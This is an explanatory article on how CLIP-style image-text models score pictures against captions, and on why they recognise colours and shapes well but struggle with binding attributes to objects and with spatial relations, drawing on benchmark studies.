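# What CLIP-style models recognise about simple shapes and colours, and why binding and spatial relations are harder

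## How a CLIP-style model scores an image against a caption

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that measures how well a text fits an image. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). It has one encoder for images and another for texts, and each turns its input into a vector called an embedding. Training adjusts the encoders so that an image and a matching text get similar embeddings. Later models such as OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 share this design, and all models that use it are called CLIP-style models. People use them to sort images into categories, to search image collections by text, and as parts of larger systems that describe or generate images.

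CLIP-style models are good at identifying what an image contains but much worse at telling how the contents fit together, such as which of two objects is red or which is on the left. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an image search for a dog to the left of a sofa, which returns dogs and sofas in either arrangement. Finding the cause requires following an image and a caption through the model and checking what information remains at each step. A simple scene is enough for this, with a red cube to the left of a blue sphere from the viewer's perspective.

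### From image to image embedding

Most current image encoders are vision transformers, a design from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The encoder cuts the picture into square patches. A picture H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches of P by P pixels, gives N = HW/P² patches. The B/16 version of CLIP takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches. Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) starts from pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, which gives a grid of 16 by 16 patches, or 256 in total.

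A linear projection turns the pixels of each patch into a vector. To represent location, the encoder adds a position embedding, a learned vector that depends only on where the patch sits in the sequence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that at the start of training these embeddings carry no information about the picture's two-dimensional layout, so the encoder has to learn all spatial relations between patches from the data.

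The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every patch's vector with a weighted mix of all the patches' vectors, where the weights depend on the vectors themselves. The last layer outputs one vector per patch, and this set of vectors is the patch grid. A vector from the cube's region can encode "red" and "cube" together, and its position in the grid gives the cube's location.

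Comparing a whole picture with a whole caption takes a single vector, so the encoder condenses the patch grid into one. This step is pooling, and CLIP-style models do it in several ways:

- With a class token: the encoder puts one extra learned vector in front of the patches, runs it through all the layers with them, and uses its final state as the summary of the picture. The vision transformers in the original CLIP work like this.
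- With an attention head: a small extra layer at the end computes a weighted combination of the patch vectors. SigLIP 2 pools in this way.
- With a plain average over the grid, as in some models that use a convolutional network in place of a transformer.

CLIP then applies one more linear projection, into a space shared with the text encoder, and scales the result to length one to produce the image embedding. In a base-size vision transformer, each patch vector has 768 numbers, so a grid of 196 patches holds about 150,000 numbers. The image embedding replaces all of them with a single vector of ordinary width.

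### From caption to text embedding

The text encoder, also a transformer, splits the caption into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (49,152 entries in CLIP), and adds a marker at the start and another at the end. In CLIP, each token's vector can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the end marker's vector can combine information from the whole caption. CLIP projects this vector into the shared space and scales it to length one. The encoder processes all the tokens in parallel, so it adds a position embedding to each one to record word order, as the image encoder does with patches. Captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere", can therefore receive different embeddings.

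The two encoders work separately. The image encoder has no access to the caption, so the same image embedding has to work for any caption it is later compared with. This makes the models efficient on large collections, because a search engine can compute the image embeddings once, store them, and compare each new query with the stored vectors.

### The native score

The model compares an image embedding x with a text embedding y by their cosine similarity,

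$$s(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert},$$

where x·y is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Since both vectors already have length one, the division changes nothing and the score is just x·y. This is the native score, with nothing added to the model and nothing retrained.

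To classify an image, the user writes one caption per category, scores the image against each, and picks the category whose caption scores highest. Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot transfer because the model needs no labelled examples of the new task. They found that putting the category name in the template "A photo of a ..." raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by 1.3 percentage points over using the name alone. The template probably helps because single-word texts are rare in the training data.

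When the model chooses between two captions, the decision depends on the sign of x·(y₁ − y₂), as Mostajabdaveh and Zhou write it. Whatever the two text embeddings have in common cancels. If the captions differ only in which object has which colour, the choice depends only on how this changes the text embedding and whether the image embedding varies along the same direction.

### The contrastive loss

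Training starts from two encoders with random weights and shows them large batches of matching pairs. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write CLIP's loss, the quantity that training drives down, in a form equivalent to

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right).$$

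N is the number of pairs in the batch, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the embeddings of the i-th image and its caption. The first fraction compares the score of the true pair with the scores of that image against all N captions. It lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as the model's probability for the right caption. The second fraction does the same in the other direction, for caption i against all N images. The logarithm of each fraction is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The factor in front averages over the pairs and both directions, and its minus sign means that a lower loss is better.

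The remaining symbol, t, is a learned scale that sets how much a small lead in similarity counts. In CLIP it starts at about 14, where a lead of 0.1 over one rival caption gives odds of roughly 4 to 1. CLIP caps t at 100, where the same lead gives odds of about 22,000 to 1.

CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch held 32,768 right pairings and more than a billion wrong ones. A model that gave every caption the same score would have a loss of log N, or about 10.4. The loss treats every other image's caption as wrong, although some may fit. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption noisy and imperfect. Their model, SigLIP, replaces the competition within the batch with a separate yes-or-no classification of whether each image and text belong together. Its encoders and native score have the same form as CLIP's.

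### Concepts, binding and spatial relations

The scene of the red cube and the blue sphere can test a score in different ways, depending on which captions compete.

| What the score has to get right | Must score higher | Must score lower |
|---|---|---|
| Concept recognition | "red", "blue"; "cube", "sphere" | "green"; "cylinder" |
| Binding | "a red cube and a blue sphere" | "a blue cube and a red sphere" |
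| Spatial relation | "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere" | "a red cube to the right of a blue sphere" |

Concept recognition means scoring the colours and shapes in an image above those that are absent. The formal definition in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) requires the lowest-scoring colour in the image to score above the highest-scoring absent colour, and likewise for shapes.

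Binding means representing which attribute belongs to which object. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, compare two lists. A feature code has one entry per feature and records whether that feature occurs anywhere in the scene. An object code has one entry per possible object, such as "red cube" or "blue cube", and records whether that object occurs. The object code determines the feature code, but not the reverse. For example, a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere has the same feature code as a scene with a blue cube and a red sphere, but a different object code. Good results on pictures of single objects are no evidence of binding, because if the only colour is red and the only shape is a cube, the object must be a red cube.

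A spatial relation describes where one object lies relative to another. A model can identify both objects correctly and still get the relation wrong. If a red cube and a blue sphere sitting side by side swap places, the objects are the same and the relation's axis is still horizontal, but its polarity, meaning which object is on the left, has reversed. A false caption can also use the same words as the true one with the objects swapped, as in "a blue sphere to the left of a red cube".

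### How experiments separate these abilities

The false captions for binding and spatial relations in the table are hard negatives, which combine the same or nearly the same concepts as the right caption in the wrong way. A false caption about a green cylinder would be an easy negative, because recognising concepts is enough to reject it. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, made hard negatives in large numbers by swapping words in descriptions of real photographs, for example "the grass is eating the horse" for "the horse is eating the grass". However, a reader can reject that false caption without looking at the picture. Coloured shapes avoid this problem, since a blue cube is as plausible as a red one. Hard negatives can also be images, as when one caption is scored against two pictures that differ only in arrangement.

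Chance level is the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 50% with two captions and 20% with five. A model can beat chance without any ability to bind, so chance is not always the right baseline. In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022), each two-object image comes with one correct label and four wrong ones. If the image shows a red cube and a yellow sphere and the correct label is "red cube", two of the wrong labels are the swaps "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and the other two each name at least one colour or shape missing from the image. A model that recognised colours and shapes perfectly but could not bind them could rule out those last two and guess among the remaining three, for an accuracy of about 33%.

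A model may also have memorised "red cube" as a unit, without learning a general way to join a colour to a shape. Researchers can test for this by keeping some combinations out of training. The same study used three shapes and eight colours, which make 24 combinations, and held out ten, including green cube. Every colour and shape still appeared in training in other combinations. However, the ten were held out only from the study's own training, and CLIP may well have seen green cubes among its original 400 million training pairs.

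All of these tests use the native score, so a failure may come from either encoder or from a mismatch between the two. Researchers use linear probes to examine one encoder at a time. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry of an embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results, while the encoder stays fixed. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) train one probe per shape. The probe for cubes predicts the cube's colour from the embedding of a two-object scene. There are eight possible colours, so chance accuracy is 12.5%. The researchers test the probe only on pairs of colour and shape that were not in its training data.

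A successful probe shows that the information is in the embedding in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. The native score is also a weighted sum of the image embedding's entries, but its weights must come from the embedding of an actual caption, while a probe can use any weights. A probe can therefore succeed even when every caption fails. A failed linear probe does not prove that the information is missing, since a more complex classifier might still find it. Huang and colleagues therefore compare several kinds of probe before estimating how much information an embedding contains.

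### Why a sum of concepts cannot bind

A small calculation shows how a model could recognise every concept and still be unable to bind. Suppose that each concept has its own vector of six numbers, with a 1 in its own place and 0 elsewhere, in the order red, blue, green, cube, sphere, cylinder. Suppose also that both encoders simply add up the vectors of the concepts that occur. Then

"a red cube and a blue sphere" = red + cube + blue + sphere = (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0)

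"a blue cube and a red sphere" = blue + cube + red + sphere = (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0)

The picture of the red cube and the blue sphere also has the embedding (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0). Its similarity is 0.5 to the word "red" and 0 to "green", so concept recognition works. The caption "a green cube and a blue sphere" has the embedding (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and scores 0.75. The correct caption and the colour-swapped one, "a blue cube and a red sphere", both score 1.

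Any set of concept vectors produces this tie, because addition gives the same result in any order. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equality for image embeddings that are sums of this kind. The model also fails if only one encoder adds. If only the text encoder does, the two captions have the same embedding and tie on every picture. If only the image encoder does, the captions may have different embeddings, but the two colour-swapped pictures share one, so the same caption scores higher on both and is wrong for one of them. Relations have the same problem, because "cube behind sphere" and "sphere behind cube" have the same sum.

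The tie comes from the adding, not from using a single vector. If each embedding had a seventh number that was 1 when red and cube belong to the same object and 0 otherwise, the right caption would still score 1 on the picture, but the swapped caption would drop to about 0.89.

A bag of concepts is a representation that records which concepts occur but not how they combine. The additive model is one by construction, but a trained transformer isn't necessarily one, because its layers can compute much more than sums. Whether real CLIP-style models are bags of concepts is therefore an empirical question. Uselis and colleagues report that sums of concept vectors account for most, but not all, of the variation between CLIP's scene embeddings.

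## Recognising a single coloured shape

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* introduced the Concept Binding Benchmark, which gives the cleanest measurements of how well CLIP recognises a single object. Its computer-rendered scenes are divided into three sets. One shows single objects, another shows two objects of different colours and shapes, and the third has captions that describe how two objects are arranged. The single-object set has 9,592 pictures, each showing a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of eight colours (blue, grey, yellow, brown, green, purple, red or cyan). Each picture comes with one correct label, such as "red cube", and four wrong ones drawn at random from the other 23 combinations of colour and shape.

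Fourteen of the 24 combinations are for training and eight form the generalisation split. The other two, brown cube and green cylinder, are for validation, which means choosing the best version of a model during training. The training group includes all eight spheres, so every held-out combination is a cube or a cylinder. The researchers first tested CLIP frozen, with OpenAI's released weights unchanged. For frozen CLIP, the groups are just three sets of pictures with different objects, but they matter more for the models the researchers trained later.

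| Model | Training pairs | Validation pairs | Generalisation pairs | Generalisation errors: only colour wrong | Generalisation errors: only shape wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 94.2% | 97.8% | 92.4% | 83% | 15% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 99.0% | 89.1% | 78.5% | 0.1% | 93% |
| CLIP with retrained colour and shape words | 95.0% | 84.6% | 88.7% | 85% | 13% |
| Sum of learned word vectors | 99.8% | 45.0% | 85.2% | 95% | 1% |

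Frozen CLIP chose the right label for more than 90% of the pictures in every group. The larger version of BLIP, another vision-language model, did slightly better, with 97.5% on the generalisation split.

Random guessing would score 20%, but a model could score far higher by recognising colour alone. Only two of the 23 possible wrong labels share the object's colour, so for about two-thirds of the pictures, none of the wrong labels offered has the right colour. If every combination was equally likely to be drawn, a model that recognised only colour would score about 83%, and one that recognised only shape would score about 54%. Frozen CLIP scores higher than both, so it must be using colour and shape together. On the generalisation split, however, it scores only nine points more than a model using colour alone would.

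The mix of wrong labels also affects the kinds of errors CLIP makes. Frozen CLIP mislabelled about 240 of the 3,195 pictures in the generalisation split, and in 83% of those cases it got the shape right and the colour wrong. But seven of the 23 wrong labels differ from the right one only in colour, and just two differ only in shape, so choosing wrong labels at random would produce 3.5 times as many colour-only errors as shape-only errors. CLIP made 5.6 times as many. It does seem to be worse at colour than at shape, but by less than the raw figure suggests.

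### Why fine-tuning hurt

The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP, continuing its training on the fourteen training combinations with all 429 million weights free to change. Accuracy on those combinations rose to 99.0%, but accuracy on the generalisation split fell to 78.5%. The type of error also changed, with 93% of errors now having the right colour but the wrong shape.

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* attributes the drop to overfitting: the model learned the particular combinations in the training set at the expense of others. This could produce shape errors because red, purple and cyan occur in training on spheres and cylinders but never on cubes, so a model can lower its training loss by learning that red things are not cubes. Given a picture of a red cube, it will then tend to choose "red sphere" or "red cylinder" if either is among the five labels. If the labels are drawn evenly, about a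 third of the pictures will have a label with the right colour and the wrong shape. Shape errors occurred on a fifth of all pictures, so the fine-tuned model must have picked the wrong shape in roughly six out of ten cases where it could, which is worse than if it had ignored shape.

Results from a lighter training method give some support to this explanation. Compositional soft prompting leaves both encoders unchanged and retrains only the input vectors for the eleven colour and shape words. It reached 88.7% on the generalisation split, also below frozen CLIP. When the researchers lowered the score of every label that had been correct in training by a fixed amount, chosen on separate data, accuracy rose to 96.3%. The model could still recognise the held-out objects, but a bias towards familiar labels had hidden this. The researchers applied this correction only to soft prompting, so it may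 not help the fully fine-tuned model.

### Shades, and the trouble with black and white

Eight basic colour names are a small vocabulary, and picking from five labels is easier than naming a colour without a list. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) tested how six generative models name 330 colour chips that are standard in research on human colour naming. These models write their answers instead of scoring captions. On the 111 most typical chips, they agreed with people 83% to 100% of the time. On all 330, they agreed with two computational models of human naming 64% to 83% of the time. The models tested are not CLIP-style, but the drop suggests that results on typical colours may not generalise to other colours.

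The evidence on how CLIP-style models handle finer shades depends on the measure used. Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, gave neural networks an odd-one-out task with colours. According to *Categorical Colour Perception in artificial networks*, a summary of this work, networks trained on images alone matched much of the human data, and models such as CLIP accounted for the rest.

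Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, used a more graded standard, a model of colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people, in which one colour can belong partly to several of 86 categories. They drew the 330 chips as shaded spheres and checked whether colours that people categorise alike also have similar image embeddings. The eleven encoders differed little in how they separated whole categories. On the graded measure, masked autoencoders, which learn without captions by filling in hidden parts of pictures, reached a correlation of 0.67 with the human data, while CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 reached between 0.44 and 0.56. Igali and Shamoi suggest that a network has to keep exact colours to rebuild pixels, but not to match captions. The encoders also differ in data and size, so the training method may not fully explain the difference.

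In *Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2025) used a board game to test colour associations rather than just colour names. They asked six people to pick a colour for each of 34 words and compared their choices with the colours that CLIP scored highest out of 480. The choices differed clearly for nine words, including abstract ones such as "rage" and "peace", but also "apple", for which people chose reds and CLIP chose greens. With only six people, the test could easily have missed smaller differences.

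A much larger failure involves black, white and grey. For *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) generated 440,000 images, each with one simple shape on a plain background, in eleven basic colours. CLIP had to choose among eleven captions of the form "The color of the object is red". For a coloured shape, it was right 93% of the time on a black, white or grey background and 83% of the time on a background of another colour. For a black, white or grey shape on a coloured background, it was right on fewer than one image in 500 and almost always chose the background colour. When the shape and the background were both black, white or grey, accuracy was 74%. CLIP can therefore tell these three apart, but when the picture also contains another colour, it usually chooses that colour instead.

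The words themselves are not rare. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found "black" in 3.2% and "white" in 3% of the captions in LAION, the collection of web images used to train OpenCLIP, though OpenAI's training data may differ. They argue that colours are easy to learn because they are visible in the picture and look much the same from one object to the next, as with black shoes and a black horse. Arias and colleagues suspect that CLIP does not learn to treat black, white and grey as colours because they are so common as picture backgrounds, but they did not test this.

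The same experiment included images in which the shape and background had different colours, neither of them black, white or grey. CLIP chose the shape's colour 83% of the time when the captions described "the object", and the background's colour 81% of the time when they described "the background". A strict bag of concepts could not do this, because a red triangle on green and a green triangle on red would have the same embedding. CLIP's image embedding must therefore carry some information about which colour belongs to the shape and which to the background.

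Igali and Shamoi found a related difference in photographs. Linear probes on CLIP-style encoders predicted the main object's colour 12 to 14 percentage points more accurately than the background's, while the gap for masked autoencoders was at most two points. Telling an object from its background is probably easier than telling two objects apart, because a background surrounds the object in every picture.

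### When the picture contains a word

Text in an image can override the colour shown. The standard test is the Stroop task from psychology, in which people see a colour word printed in ink of another colour, such as "RED" in blue, and have to name the ink colour. They are slower and make more mistakes than when the word and ink match.

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether CLIP and SigLIP 2 could identify the ink colour of a printed colour word. They printed ten colour words in ten inks, one word per image, and had the models choose among ten captions of the form "The text is written in red color". Both models were always right when word and ink agreed. When they conflicted, CLIP picked the true ink colour for 20% of the images and SigLIP 2 for 5–6%, below the 10% expected from guessing. When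 the captions instead described which word was written, CLIP was correct 97.8% of the time and SigLIP 2 100%. On a larger set of 23,338 images with varied backgrounds and brightness, CLIP named the ink correctly for 15.9%.

Poor colour recognition cannot explain these scores. When the researchers replaced the colour words with scrambled letters in the same ink, CLIP chose the ink colour for about 78% of the images. Arias and colleagues found the same pattern with ten colour words on a white background. CLIP chose the ink colour for 16.7% of the images and the written colour for 81.1%. Adding a coloured background cut the share of correct answers to about 2%.

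To find the cause, Teker and colleagues extracted from CLIP's image embeddings a typical vector for each written word and each ink colour. The word vectors were about twice as long as the ink vectors. The ink vectors also pointed in similar directions (average cosine similarity 0.79), which makes the inks hard to tell apart. Swapping one word's vector for another's inside an embedding always moved the score to the new word's caption, but the same swap with ink colours worked in only 37% of cases. The researchers note that their method may not capture colour fully.

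Arias and colleagues found another possible contributor in the image encoder, where some units respond both to a colour and to its written name. Where such units dominate, the later layers would receive similar signals from the written word "red" and from red ink.

### Less common shapes

Cubes, spheres and cylinders are easy to tell apart. Polygons are harder because some, such as a hexagon and a heptagon, differ by only one side. In *Forgotten Polygons*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 images of single regular polygons in various colours, sizes and rotations. For each image, they averaged the encoder's patch vectors, found the 20 images with the most similar averages, and counted how many showed the same shape. They also asked generative models built on these encoders to name the shape. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, and Janus-Pro,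 which uses a SigLIP encoder.

| Shape | Similar images with the same shape, CLIP encoder | Correctly named by LLaVA-1.5 | Similar images with the same shape, SigLIP encoder | Correctly named by Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 95% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Square | 95% | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| Pentagon | 65% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| Hexagon | 50% | 5% | 47% | 100% |
| Heptagon | 44% | 0% | 46% | 0.6% |
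| Octagon | 48% | 0% | 43% | 65% |

Rudman and colleagues go too far in concluding that the encoders are "shape-blind" to less common polygons, which they point out are mentioned in books far less often than triangles and squares. The hexagon row shows that fewer than half of a hexagon's closest neighbours in the SigLIP encoder are hexagons, yet Janus-Pro named every hexagon correctly, so the encoder must have passed on enough information to identify it. An image's neighbours depend on everything in its vectors, including colour and size, so the vectors can contain shape information even when many of the closest images show other shapes. Some of LLaVA-1.5's failures may also come from its language model, which named only two-thirds of the polygons correctly when asked in words, without a picture.

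Linear probes show more directly what information the encoders hold. In *GeoDANO*, Cho, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained them on line diagrams from geometry problems. Probes on OpenCLIP and SigLIP told segments, triangles, squares and pentagons apart without error. When sorting four-sided figures into trapezoids, parallelograms and rectangles, they were 85% accurate for OpenCLIP and 89% for SigLIP. They identified the size of an angle, from 13 options in steps of five degrees, with 65% accuracy for OpenCLIP and 77% for SigLIP. Accuracy on angles was only 22% for DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, so training on captions does not by itself prevent an encoder from capturing geometric detail.

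The probes were trained on 50,000 labelled diagrams per task, while the native score uses only the caption. CLIP also confuses similar shapes when it searches for images by caption. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested this with captions that listed the coloured shapes in each image. CLIP most often confused hexagons with pentagons, followed by stars with triangles and squares with hexagons. Each image contained three shapes, which makes the task harder than recognising one, but the errors were concentrated in pairs that look alike.

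CLIP-style models are therefore reliable on single objects only when the shape is familiar, the colour is typical and not surrounded by a stronger one, the image contains no competing text, and the labels are few and clearly different.

### Why one object cannot test binding

Within those limits, a high score still leaves binding untested. Suppose that a model scores a label by adding two numbers, one for how well the colour word fits the picture and one for how well the shape word fits:

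$$s(\text{colour},\text{shape})=a(\text{colour})+b(\text{shape}).$$

For a picture of a green cube, a model that recognises concepts gives "green" the highest a among the colours and "cube" the highest b among the shapes. Each of the other 23 labels has the wrong colour, the wrong shape or both, so its sum is lower than the sum for "green cube". The sum does not represent the fact that the green thing and the cube are the same object.

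Holding out colour-shape combinations from training does not close this gap, because an additive model can learn "green" from green spheres and "cube" from blue cubes, then add the two to recognise a held-out green cube.

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* includes a model of this kind, shown in the last row of the benchmark table above. It learns one vector per word, adds the vectors for colour and shape, and compares the sum with CLIP's frozen image embedding. It reached 85.2% on the generalisation split, seven points below CLIP's text encoder. It did much worse on the two validation pairs, perhaps because their colours, brown and green, appear in its training data only on spheres. When the images included a second object with its own colour and shape, the model's accuracy on held-out combinations fell to 21%, about chance.

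## Telling which colour belongs to which shape

That second object comes from the benchmark's two-object set, where recognising concepts is no longer enough to find the right label. For a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere with the correct label "red cube", two of the four wrong labels are the swaps "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and the other two are random. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* reports these accuracies, with 20,000 examples in each group:

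| Model | Training pairs | Validation pairs | Generalisation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 27.0% | 7.2% | 31.4% |
| BLIP, smaller version | 27.8% | 8.4% | 28.0% |
| BLIP, larger version | 22.7% | 15.8% | 40.6% |
| CLIP with retrained colour and shape words | 37.6% | 21.0% | 11.2% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 86.9% | 6.3% | 0.25% |

On single objects, frozen CLIP had scored above 90% in every group.

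### Errors that point to a bag of concepts

A model that guessed blindly would score 20%. One that recognised every concept perfectly but couldn't bind them could rule out only the two random labels, and would score about 33%. Frozen CLIP's scores of 27.0% and 31.4% fall between the two, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which description fits it better.

The errors are more informative, and frozen CLIP's are very close to those of a bag of concepts, which would never get both words wrong and would divide its errors evenly between colour and shape. Frozen CLIP got only the colour wrong in 53.1% of its errors, only the shape wrong in 45.4% and both wrong in 1.5%. A model that guessed blindly would get both wrong far more often. Half of its errors would be swaps, which have one word right, and the other half would be random labels. If the researchers drew the random labels evenly from the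 20 available, 13 of which have both the wrong colour and the wrong shape, a blind guesser would get both words wrong in about a third of its errors (½ × 13/20 = 32.5%).

The very low score on the validation pairs needs another explanation, since random guessing would do better than 7.2%. The 33% figure assumes that the correct label and the two swaps tie, but real scores almost never do. Suppose a model scores each label by adding one number for the colour and one for the shape. "Red cube" then beats "yellow cube" only if red scores higher than yellow, and beats "red sphere" only if cube scores higher than sphere. If each has an even chance and the two are independent, both hold a quarter of the time. Such a model would average 25%, but its accuracy on particular objects could be far higher or lower, depending on which colours and shapes it responds to most strongly.

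The validation group has only two pairs, brown cube and green cylinder. If brown and green tend to score lower than the other object's colour, a swapped pair will nearly always outscore the correct one, though the study did not test this. For the same reason, the larger BLIP model's 40.6% on the generalisation pairs may not be evidence of even weak binding. A model that only adds separate colour and shape scores could reach 40.6% on a group whose colours and shapes tend to score high, and the same BLIP model scored just 22.7% on the training pairs.

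Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on held-out pairs, as it had with single objects, but with two objects it left the model right on only one generalisation example in 400. This is probably largely because a swap often turns a held-out object into a familiar one. When a green cube appears next to a red sphere, for example, the swapped label for the cube is "green sphere", which was a correct label in training, while "green cube" never was. A model that has learned to score familiar labels higher will pick the swap every time. Lowering the scores of familiar labels had helped with single objects but brought no similar gain with two.

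### Whole captions instead of single labels

Koishigarina and colleagues argue that labels for a single object are not a fair test when the picture contains two. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions that describe them as fully as possible. For a picture of a yellow sphere and a red cube, the wrong label "yellow cube" takes its colour from one object and its shape from the other, so it could summarise the scene better than "yellow sphere", which describes only one object. They therefore compared each picture with two full captions, such as "yellow sphere and red cube" and "red sphere and yellow cube". Both captions mention every colour and shape in the picture, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

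The researchers used three sets of computer-generated scenes. The first follows CLEVR, a standard collection of rendered shapes, and has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. The second, PUG:SPAR, has 32 animals and shows two of them in a realistic setting in each image. The animals are blue, red, or covered in grass or stone, but the blue and grass ones are always on the left and the red and stone ones are always on the right. The researchers made their own version, PUG:SPARE, to remove this pattern. It has 12 animals in eight colours, and each colour can appear on either side.

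| Scenes | Different captions | Right caption chosen over the swap | Right caption chosen from all captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 192 | 56% or 58% | 36% |
| PUG:SPAR | 1,984 | 51% or 53% | 9% |
| PUG:SPARE | 3,696 | 50% | 6% |

Koishigarina and colleagues give slightly different figures in two places for the first two sets, but the difference hardly matters. The CLEVR result looks a little better than chance, but it comes from test scenes with only 19 combinations of two coloured shapes. The same model scored 49% on the much larger training portion, before training on any of these scenes. A smaller version of CLIP also scored 49% on the test scenes. CLIP therefore still fails when given full captions, so the unfairness of single labels cannot be the main reason for its failure.

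The last column gives how often CLIP picked the right caption out of 192. On CLEVR it did so 36% of the time, while random guessing would succeed about once in 200 attempts. A model that recognised every concept but could not bind them would narrow the list to two captions in most scenes and choose correctly about half the time. CLIP comes fairly close to this on simple shapes. On the animals it also has trouble recognising the concepts themselves, so only the comparison with the swapped caption isolates binding there.

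CLIP can learn these distinctions when training requires them. After fine-tuning with swapped captions as hard negatives, it chose the right caption with 100% accuracy on all three test sets. For these tests, the researchers held out particular pairs of objects, so a brown cube might appear beside a blue sphere in training and beside a red cylinder in the test. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* set a much harder test by holding out the brown cube altogether.

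Koishigarina and colleagues also tested CLIP on conjunctive search, a task from research on human vision. Each picture contains many green spheres and red cubes, and the task is to tell whether it also contains a single red sphere. Adding that sphere introduces no new colour or shape, so a list of the concepts in the picture doesn't help. They compared each picture with two captions, only one of which mentioned the red sphere. CLIP performed at chance on pictures with five to fifty objects.

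*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) used a method that highlights the regions of a picture that contribute most to its score with a caption. For "a green circle", the method highlighted the green circle. For "a green square", which the picture did not contain, it highlighted both the green circle and a red square, each of which matched one of the two concepts. This is only one picture, but the result is what we would expect if the score were a sum of separate matches for "green" and "square".

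### Why CLIP calls a lemon purple

Most fruits have a usual colour, unlike cubes and spheres, and this makes CLIP's errors systematic rather than random. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) placed photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side on a white background, making 494 pictures. CLIP had to complete a sentence such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is ..." with red, yellow, purple, green or orange. They then repeated the test with pictures from an image generator of the same kinds of produce in unusual colours, such as a red lemon.

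| Picture | Right colour | Colour of the other object |
|---|---|---|
| One object, natural colour | 92.9% | – |
| Two objects, natural colours | 1.1% | 93.2% |
| One object, unnatural colour | about 80% | – |
| Two objects, unnatural colours | 43.6% | 51.7% |

When a lemon lay beside an aubergine, CLIP chose purple for the lemon and yellow for the aubergine. Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias. In their account, the word "lemon" is so closely associated with yellow that it already covers both the lemon and its colour. The caption still leaves out the aubergine, so CLIP chooses "purple", the only option closely associated with it.

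A variant of the earlier sum of concepts reproduces this. Give the picture a 1 for each of lemon, yellow, aubergine and purple, in that order, so that its embedding is (1, 1, 1, 1). Suppose that the word "lemon" brings half of "yellow" with it and has the vector (1, 0.5, 0, 0). Then

"lemon" + "yellow" = (1, 1.5, 0, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.69 to the picture

"lemon" + "purple" = (1, 0.5, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the picture

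The second caption scores higher because it covers more of the picture, while the first counts yellow one and a half times. If "lemon" brought no yellow with it, both captions would score 0.71. The calculation also fits the results for unnatural colours. For a red lemon beside a green aubergine, the word "lemon" favours neither "red" nor "green", so the calculation gives a tie. CLIP did choose almost evenly, picking the wrong colour 51.7% of the time and the right one 43.6%. The wrong colour's small lead may mean that some pull towards the other object remains even without a familiar colour.

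The bias hardly depends on the details of the test. With nine CLIP image encoders of different sizes and designs, the model chose the right colour between 1% and 12% of the time. Putting one object above the other, placing them diagonally or making one larger made almost no difference. Yamada and colleagues found the same pattern with parts instead of colours when they tested CLIP on rendered scenes of two objects, asking it to complete sentences such as "In this picture, the plant has ...". They also inspected 100 of CLIP's mistakes on colour questions about everyday photographs and attributed about half to the bias. In one, CLIP chose black for a banana pictured with black-and-white portraits.

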